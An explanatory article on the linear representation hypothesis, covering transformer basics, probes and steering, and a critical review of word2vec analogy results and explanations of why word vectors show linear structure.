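# Linear features from word embeddings to transformer residual streams

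## What does "linear" mean when said of a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers, using weights set during training. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a given text. Between input and output, the text exists only as lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which is one widely used answer, networks represent features of the input, such as whether a word is plural or a sentence is in French, as directions in the space of those numbers. The hypothesis has a weak form, which covers only some of the features a network uses, and a strong form, which covers all of them.

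The idea goes back to word vectors from 2013, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted Google Scholar results for the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found five papers up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They also found that the papers don't agree on what the phrase means. Some authors mean that a simple formula recovers a feature from an internal vector. Others mean that the vector is a sum of parts, or that adding a part changes what the model does. The layers of a transformer (the design behind most large language models) are not linear functions, though any of these meanings is easily mistaken for the claim that they are.

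### Vectors and directions

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it contains. One can draw the vector (2, 1) as an arrow on paper. The lists inside language models are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, two of the open models that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. The arithmetic is the same in any dimension. Adding two vectors means adding their corresponding numbers, and scaling a vector means multiplying every number in it by the same amount.

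The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results:

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

The dot product of (2, 1) and (3, −1) is 6 − 1 = 5. If y has length one, the dot product of x and y measures how far x extends along y's direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

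A function f is a linear map if it preserves sums and scaling, so that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = cf(x). Multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix has this property. Adding a nonzero constant afterwards breaks it, but machine-learning papers usually still call the combined operation "linear".

An embedding is the vector a model assigns to a word or token before it takes any context into account. "Bank" therefore has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or money. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also gives "ring", "spring" and "leaves" as examples of this limitation. Many papers also use "embedding" for the vectors deeper inside a transformer, which do depend on context. The narrower sense is worth keeping because finding a regularity in a table of word vectors is different from finding one in vectors that dozens of layers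 have transformed.

### One pass through a transformer

Suppose the prompt is "The queen put on her". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up an embedding for each. It then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers alternate between attention and MLP, and each computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back.

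Attention moves information between positions, through several heads that run in parallel. At position i, a head multiplies the running vector by one matrix to get a query, qᵢ. It multiplies the vectors at position i and at every earlier position j by another matrix to get keys, kⱼ. The dot products qᵢ · kⱼ serve as scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

softmax(s)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

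The weights are all positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the vectors at those positions using these weights, multiplies the result by further matrices and adds it to the residual stream at position i. In the example, a head at "her" might put most of its weight on "queen". That would carry information about royalty to the position from which the model predicts the next word, and make "crown" more likely.

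The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x)

The matrix W_in produces a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long as the residual-stream vector. The activation function φ changes each number separately, and W_out brings the list back to the original length. The simplest common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The models that Elhage and colleagues discuss use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

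Layer normalisation rescales each layer's input from the residual stream before the layer processes it. It subtracts the average of the input vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Each row's dot product with the vector gives that token's score, called a logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "crown" is 1 higher than the logit for "coat", the model treats "crown" as about 2.7 times as likely as "coat".

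### Four claims under one word

A toy model with two-dimensional vectors is enough to show how the claims differ. In this model, the royalty direction is r = (1, 0) and the gender direction is g = (0, 1). Royalty has strength 1 for royals and 0 for commoners, and gender has strength 1 for females and −1 for males.

**The vector is a sum.** On this claim a model's internal vector h for an input x is a weighted sum of fixed feature vectors. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

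h(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in the input and aᵢ is that feature's vector. In the toy model "queen" is r + g = (1, 1), "king" is r − g = (1, −1), "woman" is (0, 1) and "man" is (0, −1). It follows that queen minus king equals woman minus man: both are (0, 2). A constant offset between word pairs is what one should see if vectors are sums.

On its own, the formula is nearly trivial, since any vector is a sum of its components along the coordinate axes. To be informative, it needs the strengths to be recognisable properties of the input, and Peng and colleagues add that only a few may be active at once. Even with these conditions, the choice of features matters. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a sum of vectors for "2", "1" and "7" is the same whatever order the digits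 came in. A separate feature for each pairing of digit and position would distinguish the orders, but for ordinary language the number of pairings becomes enormous.

A linear feature may have more than one direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal collection of research notes, Chris Olah writes that his team's earlier definition had confused being one-dimensional with behaving linearly. He takes linearity to mean that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature has a longer vector. A feature that needs several dimensions could still meet both conditions.

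**A linear decoder can read the feature.** Here the claim is that some weight vector w and constant b recover the feature's strength:

w · h(x) + b ≈ z(x)

With w = g and b = 0, the toy model gives 1 for "queen" and −1 for "king". For a yes-or-no feature, the result only needs to fall on the correct side of zero. When researchers train w and b on a model's internal vectors, they get a linear probe.

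A probe can succeed by measuring something correlated with the feature it was trained to detect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) gives the example of a probe for French that may partly measure whether a passage is about men, because the French passages in its training text are disproportionately about men. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, therefore uses a harder test, in which the probe must keep working without retraining after someone changes the parts of the input on which the feature depends.

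**Adding the vector changes behaviour.** Steering replaces an internal vector h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the feature's vector and α sets the amount. The claim is that the output then changes as if the feature had been present. Adding 2g to the toy "king" gives (1, −1) + (0, 2) = (1, 1), which is "queen". To see an effect on behaviour, give the toy model an unembedding with two tokens: "she" with row (0, 1) and "he" with row (0, −1). Before the addition the logits are −1 for "she" and 1 for "he", so "she" has a probability of 0.12. Afterwards it has 0.88. The royalty readout is 1 both times, and that matters too, because Park and colleagues require a steering vector to leave alone any concept that can vary independently of the target.

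**The layer is a linear map.** This claim concerns the function that takes the vectors at one layer to those at the next:

h_next = Mh

with the same matrix M for every input. If it held across a whole transformer, one could multiply all the layers together into a single matrix.

### Where the claims come apart

In the toy model, we can use the same vector to add a feature and to read it because the two feature directions are at right angles. If we change the gender direction to g = (1, 1) and leave r unchanged, "king" becomes r − g = (0, −1) and "woman" becomes (1, 1). The dot product with r now gives "king" a royalty of 0 and "woman" a royalty of 1, the reverse of the correct values. The word vectors are still exact sums of the feature vectors, but reading royalty correctly requires a different vector. The weight vector (1, −1) works, giving 1 for both royals and 0 for both commoners. In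 *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) conclude more generally that a feature's readout vector has to be nearly at right angles to the vectors of the other features, but the feature vectors need not be nearly at right angles to one another.

Sometimes no readout vector can recover a feature, even when the feature can be identified by other means. Suppose three feature vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that they add up to zero, and at most one is active at a time. The position in the plane shows which one is active. But a linear decoder for a₁ would have to return 1 on a₁, and 0 on a₂, on a₃ and on the zero vector (no feature active). The zero vector forces the constant b to be 0. Then, because a₁ = −(a₂ + a₃), the decoder returns 0 on a₁ as well. Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions a model needs if at most k features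 are active at once. The number grows roughly in proportion to k when any decoder is allowed, and roughly with k² when the decoder must be linear. In both cases it grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so a vector can hold far more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

A linear probe can also succeed when the sum claim is false. If a model stored a quantity z as the vector (z, z²), a probe could recover z exactly by reading the first coordinate. But doubling z wouldn't double the vector, so the vector isn't z times a fixed direction. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence for the sum claim than people often assume.

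A probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. If the toy model had a third coordinate for plural, and the unembedding gave that coordinate zero weight, a probe would read the plural perfectly, but steering along the coordinate would not change the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and argue that a testable claim has to say which of the two it means, and for which model, layer, feature and set of inputs. Without those details, no counterexample can refute the weak form of the hypothesis, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some".

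The evidence for steering without readout is harder to interpret. Nadaf took the average difference between a model's internal vectors on prompts with and without worked examples of a task, then added that difference to the model's vectors on new prompts. The test covered 12 tasks, such as forming the past tense, on six models. Nadaf also tested whether the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding at intermediate layers, could identify the correct answer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens didn't identify the answer at any layer; the reverse happened in 3. A small nonlinear probe did identify the answer in 5 of the 10. But the added vector seems to act as an instruction to do the task, whereas Nadaf used the lens to look for the answer, and on prompts without the added vector. So the result shows that steering can work when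 the logit lens fails to identify the answer, but not that the instruction itself was unreadable.

Park and colleagues prove that readout and steering correspond under certain conditions, but their theorems concern only the final vector before the unembedding. They also show that training does not determine the angles between vectors there. Applying an invertible matrix to every token's unembedding vector, and the matching inverse transformation to the final vectors, leaves every logit the same but can change the cosine similarities. Whether two feature vectors have a cosine of zero therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

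Only the claim about layers plainly fails for a whole transformer. Doubling the attention scores in the earlier example raises the largest weight from 0.67 to 0.87, whereas a linear function would double it to 1.33. ReLU turns 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, so the outputs add up to 1, but it turns the sum of the inputs, 0, into 0. Layer normalisation gives practically the same output for a vector and its double. Elhage and colleagues say that the GELU prevents them from treating an MLP layer as linear.

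None of this rules out the other three claims. They concern the vectors at one point in the network, and a nonlinear function can produce vectors that are sums of feature vectors, that a linear decoder can read, and that respond to steering.

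## What did the word vectors of 2013 show, and how much of it has survived?

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his co-authors at Microsoft Research and Google reported that, in word vectors a neural network had learned from plain text, "queen" minus "king" approximately equaled "woman" minus "man". They reported the same pattern for many other pairs of related words. Later studies found that the standard test exaggerated this regularity. When pairs of words share a relation, their differences do point in partly the same direction, more than chance would explain. But the shared part is modest even for grammatical relations, and close to zero for relations such as synonymy.

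### Vectors from a network with a nonlinear layer

The earliest of these vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a language model that reads one word at a time and carries a hidden vector forward from each word to the next. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, give the hidden vector at step t as

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

Here w(t) is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the matrix U picks out one column of U, which is the word's vector. The matrix W multiplies the hidden vector from the previous step. The function f is the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps each coordinate to a value between 0 and 1. The network then multiplies s(t) by another matrix and applies softmax to get a probability for every possible next word. The network was trained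 only to assign high probability to the actual next word, and was given no information about plurals or gender.

The sigmoid makes the network nonlinear, so the result doesn't depend on layers being linear maps. But the word vectors are embeddings in the narrow sense, with one fixed vector per word, and they enter the formula before the sigmoid is applied. The experiment can therefore show that a nonlinear network learns input vectors with linear structure, but not whether any of that structure remains after the sigmoid.

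To look for the structure, Mikolov and colleagues used analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". They scaled all word vectors to length one, computed

y = b − a + c

and answered with the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y. This is the offset method, because it takes the vector offset b − a from one pair of words and applies it to another word.

Their grammatical test had 8,000 questions about adjectives, nouns and verbs, such as "year is to years as law is to what?". Vectors with 640 dimensions gave the right answer for 34.7% of them. Joining the vectors of several networks into one of 1,600 dimensions raised this to 39.6%, with 62.2% on verbs, 29.2% on nouns and 23.9% on adjectives. Guessing from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would get a small fraction of one percent. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts,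 reached at most 16.5% after training on the same text.

An easier task, which tested meaning, was to use the vectors to rank word pairs by how well they fit a relation, given a few example pairs such as "clothing" and "shirt". The rank correlation with the reference order was 0.275, which beat the best earlier system (0.230) but was still low.

### One analogy by hand

Suppose five words have these vectors:

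- man = (4, −1, 8)
- woman = (4, 1, 8)
- king = (8, −1, 4)
- queen = (7, 4, 4)
- crown = (8, 1, −4)

Each vector has length 9, so the cosine of any two is their dot product divided by 81. For the question "man is to woman as king is to what?", the offset woman − man is (0, 2, 0), and adding it to "king" gives y = (8, 1, 4), which also has length 9. The dot product of y with "queen" is 56 + 4 + 16 = 76, so their cosine is 0.938. The cosine with y is 0.802 for "woman", 0.778 for "man" and 0.605 for "crown".

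But "king" gets 79/81, or 0.975, so the method as described so far returns "king". The published accuracies depend on one more step. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) discards the three question words before searching for the nearest vector. In the example this leaves "queen" and "crown", and "queen" scores much higher.

The rule looks harmless, since no person would answer "king" either. It matters for what a correct answer tells us about the vectors, though.

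### Simpler models and higher scores

The same paper introduced two models that people usually call by the name of the software for training them, word2vec. CBOW (continuous bag of words) averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, and predicts the missing word. Skip-gram works the other way round and predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. Neither model has a nonlinear hidden layer. For skip-gram, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the probability of finding word o near word w as

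p(o | w) = exp(u_o · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Every word has a vector v for when it is the given word and a vector u for when it is the word to predict. The logits are plain dot products, and softmax is the only nonlinear step.

To compare models, Mikolov's group wrote 19,544 analogy questions, of which 8,869 were about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. An answer counted only if it was exactly the expected word, so a synonym was a mistake. Four kinds of model, all with 640-dimensional vectors and the same 320 million words of training text, scored as follows:

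| Model | Nonlinear hidden layer | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | yes | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | yes | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | no | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | no | 55% | 59% |

More text helped a great deal. With six billion words and 1,000 dimensions, skip-gram reached 65.6% over the whole set. The next year Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fitted dot products of word vectors directly to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts and reported 75.0% with 42 billion words. With six billion, GloVe got 71.7% and a skip-gram model they trained got 69.1%, so much of the gap between 65.6% and 75.0% doesn't come from the change of method.

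Mikolov and colleagues raised the objection that skip-gram vectors may do well at linear arithmetic because skip-gram is nearly linear. They answered that the vectors of recurrent networks also improve a lot with more training text, which suggests that nonlinear models tend to learn linear structure too. This answer is reasonable but not conclusive. Comparing the models in the table can't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity, because they differ in more than the hidden layer. For instance, CBOW predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, while the recurrent network uses only the words before it.

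Word2vec vectors also had a simpler additive property. The nearest vector to "Vietnam" + "capital" was "Hanoi", and the nearest to "Czech" + "currency" was "koruna". Mikolov and colleagues explained this from the softmax formula. Adding two word vectors multiplies their exponentials:

exp(u · (v₁ + v₂)) = exp(u · v₁) × exp(u · v₂)

A context word therefore becomes probable only if both of the added words make it reasonably probable, much as with a logical AND. Suppose "Russian" gives "Volga" a logit of 2 and "vodka" a logit of 3, while "river" gives them 2 and −1. The sum gives them 4 and 2, which makes "Volga" about seven times as likely as "vodka", although "vodka" was more likely with "Russian" alone. The sum predicts roughly the same context words as the phrase "Volga River" would, so it lies near that phrase's vector.

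This derivation explains why adding skip-gram vectors gives meaningful results, but it doesn't show that "king" is itself a sum of a royalty vector and a male vector. The evidence was also only a handful of examples without an accuracy score, and in the published list "Moscow" was nearer to "Russian" + "river" than "Volga River" was. The authors didn't think addition covered every phrase. The meaning of "Air Canada" doesn't come from combining "air" and "Canada", so they gave such phrases their own vectors.

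### What a correct answer is evidence of

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the offset method can be written without any offset. For vectors of length one, the dot product of a candidate word w with b − a + c is

cos(w, b) − cos(w, a) + cos(w, c)

Computing the cosine also means dividing by the length of b − a + c, but this length is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which word wins. The method therefore picks a word that is similar to b and c and not very similar to a. In the worked example, the score of "queen" is 0.790 for its similarity to "woman", minus 0.691 for "man", plus 0.840 for "king". The gender comparison, 0.790 − 0.691, contributes only 0.099. Without it, "queen" would still have beaten "crown", because "queen" is the nearest remaining word to "king".

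One large similarity can also lead to a wrong answer. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors gave "Mosul" instead of "Iraq". "Iraq" was slightly closer to "England", but "Mosul" was much closer to "Baghdad" (a similarity of 0.755, against 0.631 for "Iraq"), and this larger difference decided the answer.

They then scored candidates by direction alone, choosing the w for which w − c was closest in direction to b − a. Accuracy on the 19,544 questions fell from 62.7% to 14.5%, and on the earlier grammatical questions from 54.0% to 9.3%. The offsets may still have something in common despite these low scores. A test of direction ignores distance, so for "king" it can return any female word that lies in the right direction, royal or not. On the task of ranking given word pairs, where all the candidates are already related, scoring by direction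 did better than the usual method (44.8% against 38.5%).

Levy and Goldberg also built vectors without a neural network. Each coordinate recorded how strongly a word was associated with one context, measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words co-occur and how often they would by chance. They set negative values to zero. When they multiplied and divided the three similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, accuracy on the 19,544 questions was 68.2% with these vectors and 66.7% with skip-gram. Neural training is therefore not needed to do well on the test, because the co-occurrence counts already contain the patterns.

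*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested how much the offset itself contributes by comparing the full method with baselines that dropped or changed parts of it. On one set of skip-gram vectors, the full method had an average accuracy of 0.60. Dropping *a* and looking for a word near both *b* and *c* gave 0.31, and dropping both *a* and *b* and returning the nearest neighbour of *c* gave 0.24. For plurals, this last baseline reached 0.70, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 0.45, so a correct plural mostly shows that "bananas" is close to "banana". The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so the offset did contribute there.

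If all the word pairs in a relation share a common offset, the offset should also work in reverse. When Linzen reversed the analogy questions, accuracy dropped by 0.11 on average. For American cities and their states, it dropped from 0.69 to 0.17. He attributed this to many cities sharing one state, which means their offsets can't all be equal. But accuracy also dropped from 0.90 to 0.53 for well-known capitals, where that explanation doesn't apply because each country has one capital.

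When Linzen lifted the ban on answering with a word from the question, the nearest vector to b − a + c was c itself in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. So on these vectors, the result of an analogy like "king" − "man" + "woman" is usually not nearest to the expected answer, in this case "queen".

Barring the question's own words as answers can also produce false findings of bias. "Man is to doctor as woman is to what?" then cannot return "doctor", even if its vector is the closest match. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) argued that the analogy test is unsuitable for studying bias.

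The choice of questions is another weakness. By Linzen's count, about 85% of the meaning questions in the 2013 set ask for the country of a capital or the state of a city. Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors were 91% accurate on common capitals but only 15% on currencies, so the total score depends largely on the mix of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a more balanced benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, spread over inflection (such as plurals), word formation (such as adding a prefix), encyclopaedic facts (such as capitals) and dictionary relations (such as synonyms). Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that GloVe's accuracy was below 30% on BATS, compared with 75% on the older set.

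### Measuring the offsets themselves

Flaws in the analogy test don't prove that word vectors lack the linear structure it was meant to measure. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) accepted most of the criticism of the test and then measured how parallel the offsets between word vectors are.

They first worked out why the method returns c so often. For vectors of length one, the right answer d beats c only if

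(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − c · d

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, the inequality therefore requires a cosine above 0.5 between them, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. The worked example fails because woman − man is less than half as long as queen − king, even though the two offsets are almost parallel. In Google's published skip-gram vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets were about as long as the word vectors themselves, but their directions didn't agree well enough. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) and Schluter (2018) had suggested that short offsets were part of the problem in real vectors too.

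How much agreement is enough to count as a regularity? Comparing with zero is too lenient. Suppose that all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another. Every arrow from a country to a capital will then point roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the true offsets with shuffled ones, in which each starting word gets the wrong partner from the same list. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones. It is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference and 1 if true offsets are always more parallel. For the skip-gram vectors they found:

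| BATS relations | Analogy accuracy | Mean cosine, true offsets | Mean cosine, shuffled | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 69% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 16% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopaedic | 20% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary | 6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection clearly passes the shuffling test. For encyclopaedic relations, most of the agreement between offsets survives shuffling, so it reflects the positions of whole classes of words and carries little information about which capital belongs to which country. Analogy accuracy wrongly ranks encyclopaedic relations above word formation. It is also an unreliable measure of whole sets of vectors. Numberbatch, which combines text with a hand-built graph of general knowledge, had an accuracy of only 36% on the inflection questions, but its pairing consistency was 0.924, the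 highest of the six sets that Fournier and colleagues compared.

Offsets with a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.3 can still have a substantial direction in common. Suppose that every offset, scaled to length one, is the sum of a common part of length s and an individual part, and that the individual parts are at right angles to the common part and to one another. The cosine between any two offsets is then s². With a mean cosine of 0.295, s is about 0.54, which is also the cosine of each offset with the common direction. Averaging cancels much of the individual parts, so the mean of ten such offsets has a cosine of about 0.90 with the common direction. This simplified picture fits a result in the first word2vec paper, in which Mikolov and colleagues gained about ten percentage points of accuracy by averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one.

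These measurements support a weaker version of the claim that word vectors are sums. A word and its plural seem to differ by a vector shared across words, plus a larger remainder that depends on the word. For synonyms and similar relations, there is hardly any shared vector.

In *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020) found mean cosines between 0.05 and 0.11 on BATS across 19 sets of vectors. They described the offsets as closer to orthogonal than parallel. Their figures are lower than those of Fournier and colleagues, perhaps in part because they kept several correct answers for a word, while Fournier and colleagues kept only the first.

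Kennedy and colleagues then dropped the assumption of a common offset and looked for a hyperplane, a flat boundary w · h + b = 0, that separated a relation's starting words from its target words. To answer a question, they moved from the starting word at right angles to the boundary and looked for nearby words, weighting each by how much it resembled the known targets. On GloVe vectors this scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the average offset. On Google's skip-gram vectors the scores were 0.58 and 0.35. They didn't exclude the question's own words from the possible answers.

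Kennedy and colleagues tested each word pair on a boundary that they had fitted without it. This matters because a relation in BATS gives only 100 words, and in 300 dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any 100 points, however they are labelled. Separating the training words would therefore be weak evidence. The held-out result supports the claim that a linear decoder can read a feature, and shows that this can hold even when offsets are far from parallel. The feature, though, is membership of a class such as "capital city". The method relies on the closeness of the two words to match Paris with France, because the boundary only separates countries from capitals.

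None of these experiments tests steering. Adding an offset to "king" changes which word is nearest, but no model then uses the new vector in its computation.

### A direction for gender

Gender has had more attention than any other feature of word vectors, largely because of worries about bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation in their differences. The dot product of a word's vector with this direction then served as a measure of gender association, and it put many occupations on the side that stereotypes would predict. That is the readout claim again, with a decoder built from offsets. To remove the bias, they took words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and subtracted the component along the gender direction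 g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

If g has length one, w′ · g is exactly zero, and anyone who measures gender along g will find none.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender information that remained in the vectors after the removal. They took the words that had the strongest male and female associations beforehand and grouped their altered vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters largely matched the original male and female groups. A classifier trained on the labels of some of these words could also predict the labels of the others. Words with similar stereotypes had stayed close together, so "nurse" still had mostly stereotypically female neighbours.

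The classifier was nonlinear, so its success alone doesn't show that a linear decoder can read the remaining gender information. The clusters are stronger evidence that it can, because the standard algorithm for two clusters assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, which makes the boundary between them a hyperplane. Either way, the single direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues found was good enough for measuring gender, but it did not contain all the gender information in the vectors.

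## Why do word vectors have linear structure?

Word2vec's vectors have parallel offsets between pairs of words, even though nothing in its training rewards them. The offsets appear because the dot products of the vectors approximate logarithms of how often words occur together, and a logarithm turns ratios into differences. If being female multiplies a word's chances of appearing near "beard" or "dress" by the same factors for royals as for commoners, then "queen" minus "king" must equal "woman" minus "man". Published explanations differ on why the factors should be the same and why the pattern still holds in vectors with only a few hundred dimensions.

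### The table behind word2vec

Computing a softmax over the whole vocabulary at every step is slow, so people usually train skip-gram with negative sampling instead. For each word w and context word c that occur near each other, the program draws k other context words at random. It then adjusts the vectors to bring σ(v_w · u_c) closer to 1 for the real pair and closer to 0 for the random ones, where σ is the logistic sigmoid. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out which dot products are best for this task.

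Suppose a pair occurs A times in the text and B times among the random draws. Training then tries to maximise

A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x)

where x = v_w · u_c. The maximum is at σ(x) = A/(A + B), which means x = log(A/B). On average, B is k times the number of co-occurrences that chance predicts, so

v_w · u_c = PMI(w, c) − log k

If a pair occurs 40 times when 10 would be expected by chance, its PMI is log(40/10) = 1.39. With k = 5, the best dot product is the PMI minus log 5, which is 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22.

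The PMI values can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Training adjusts two much narrower tables, the word vectors and the context vectors, to make their product match the PMI table. This is matrix factorisation, and Levy and Goldberg call it implicit in this case because the program never builds the PMI table.

The formula is exact only if every dot product can take its best value independently of the others. In general, that would need about as many dimensions as there are words, but Levy and Goldberg used 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions. The dot product would also have to be minus infinity for any two words that never occur together. Real vectors can therefore only approximate the formula, and the objective gives more weight to an error on a frequent pair than to the same error on a rare one.

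With k = 1, this compromise left the trained vectors 31% away from the best possible value of the objective at 100 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000. Getting closer to the optimum doesn't always help with analogies. The PMI table with its negative entries set to zero came within 0.0001% of the optimum but answered only 44.5% of the grammatical analogy questions, compared with 59.0% for the skip-gram vectors. Levy and Goldberg suspect that skip-gram benefits from giving extra weight to frequent pairs, since grammatical questions depend on common words such as "the" and "had".

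### From equal ratios to equal offsets

The factorisation tells us what the dot products approximate. To get parallel offsets we need a further fact about language, which concerns ratios of conditional probabilities. Suppose that for every context word c

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

For example, "beard" might have a probability of 0.004 near "king" and 0.0005 near "queen", and of 0.008 near "man" and 0.001 near "woman". The king-to-queen and man-to-woman ratios are then both 8. "Throne" might have a probability of 0.02 near "king" or "queen" and 0.0001 near "man" or "woman", so both of its ratios are 1. "Throne" is 200 times as likely near "king" as near "man", but this doesn't affect the ratios because each one compares two words of the same rank.

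PMI(w, c) equals log p(c | w) − log p(c). When we take logarithms of both sides of the condition and replace PMI with dot products, the terms log p(c) and log k cancel, which leaves

(v_king − v_queen) · u_c = (v_man − v_woman) · u_c

Both sides are 2.08 for "beard" and 0 for "throne". If the equation holds for every context word and the context vectors span the space, only one vector can have these dot products, so the two offsets are equal.

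*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Jurafsky and Krishna, 2019) gives a proof based on this condition. The proof assumes that the ratios are exactly equal and that the vectors reproduce the full PMI table, and neither is true in practice. For example, "queen" occurs near "bee", and "king" near "Luther", for reasons unrelated to gender. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) objects that the proof does not establish how nearly equal the ratios have to be, how many dimensions the vectors need, or whether training learns some analogies before others.

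### Paraphrases and random walks

Gittens and his co-authors approached the problem through sums of words. *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity* (Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney, 2017) sets out to explain why "man" + "royal" lands near "king". On this account "king" paraphrases the other two words if it predicts the same context words as they do together. If the two words occur independently of each other once we know the context word c, Bayes' rule gives

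p(c | man, royal) ∝ p(c | man) p(c | royal) / p(c)

In skip-gram the product of the first two factors is proportional to exp(u_c · (v_man + v_royal)), as in the earlier explanation of why "Russian" + "river" gives "Volga River". That explanation left out the division by p(c), which favours rare words but makes no difference if all words are equally common. This assumption of equal frequency is the "uniform" of the title. Gittens and colleagues acknowledged that it is unrealistic, since real word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the hundredth most common word is about a hundredth as frequent as the most common one.

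Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, kept the idea of paraphrase but used PMI, which divides out how common the context word is. They require "king" and "woman" together to predict the same context words as "queen" and "man" together. Adding two words' PMI values gives the PMI of the pair if the words are independent of each other, both overall and given the context word. Any dependence adds an error term. The offsets are therefore parallel only where these errors are small or cancel out, which the definition of a paraphrase doesn't guarantee.

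Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, began with a model of how text comes about. A vector t represents the current topic and drifts slowly in random directions. At each step the model produces word w with a probability proportional to exp(t · v_w). Neighbouring words share almost the same topic, so the probability of finding w and w′ together is roughly the average of exp(t · (v_w + v_w′)) over all topics, divided by a constant Z². If topics are equally likely in every direction, this average depends only on the length of v_w + v_w′:

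log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2n − 2 log Z

where n is the number of dimensions. For a single word, log p(w) is about |v_w|² / 2n − log Z. Subtracting the two single-word terms from the pair's term cancels everything except the cross term, so

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / n

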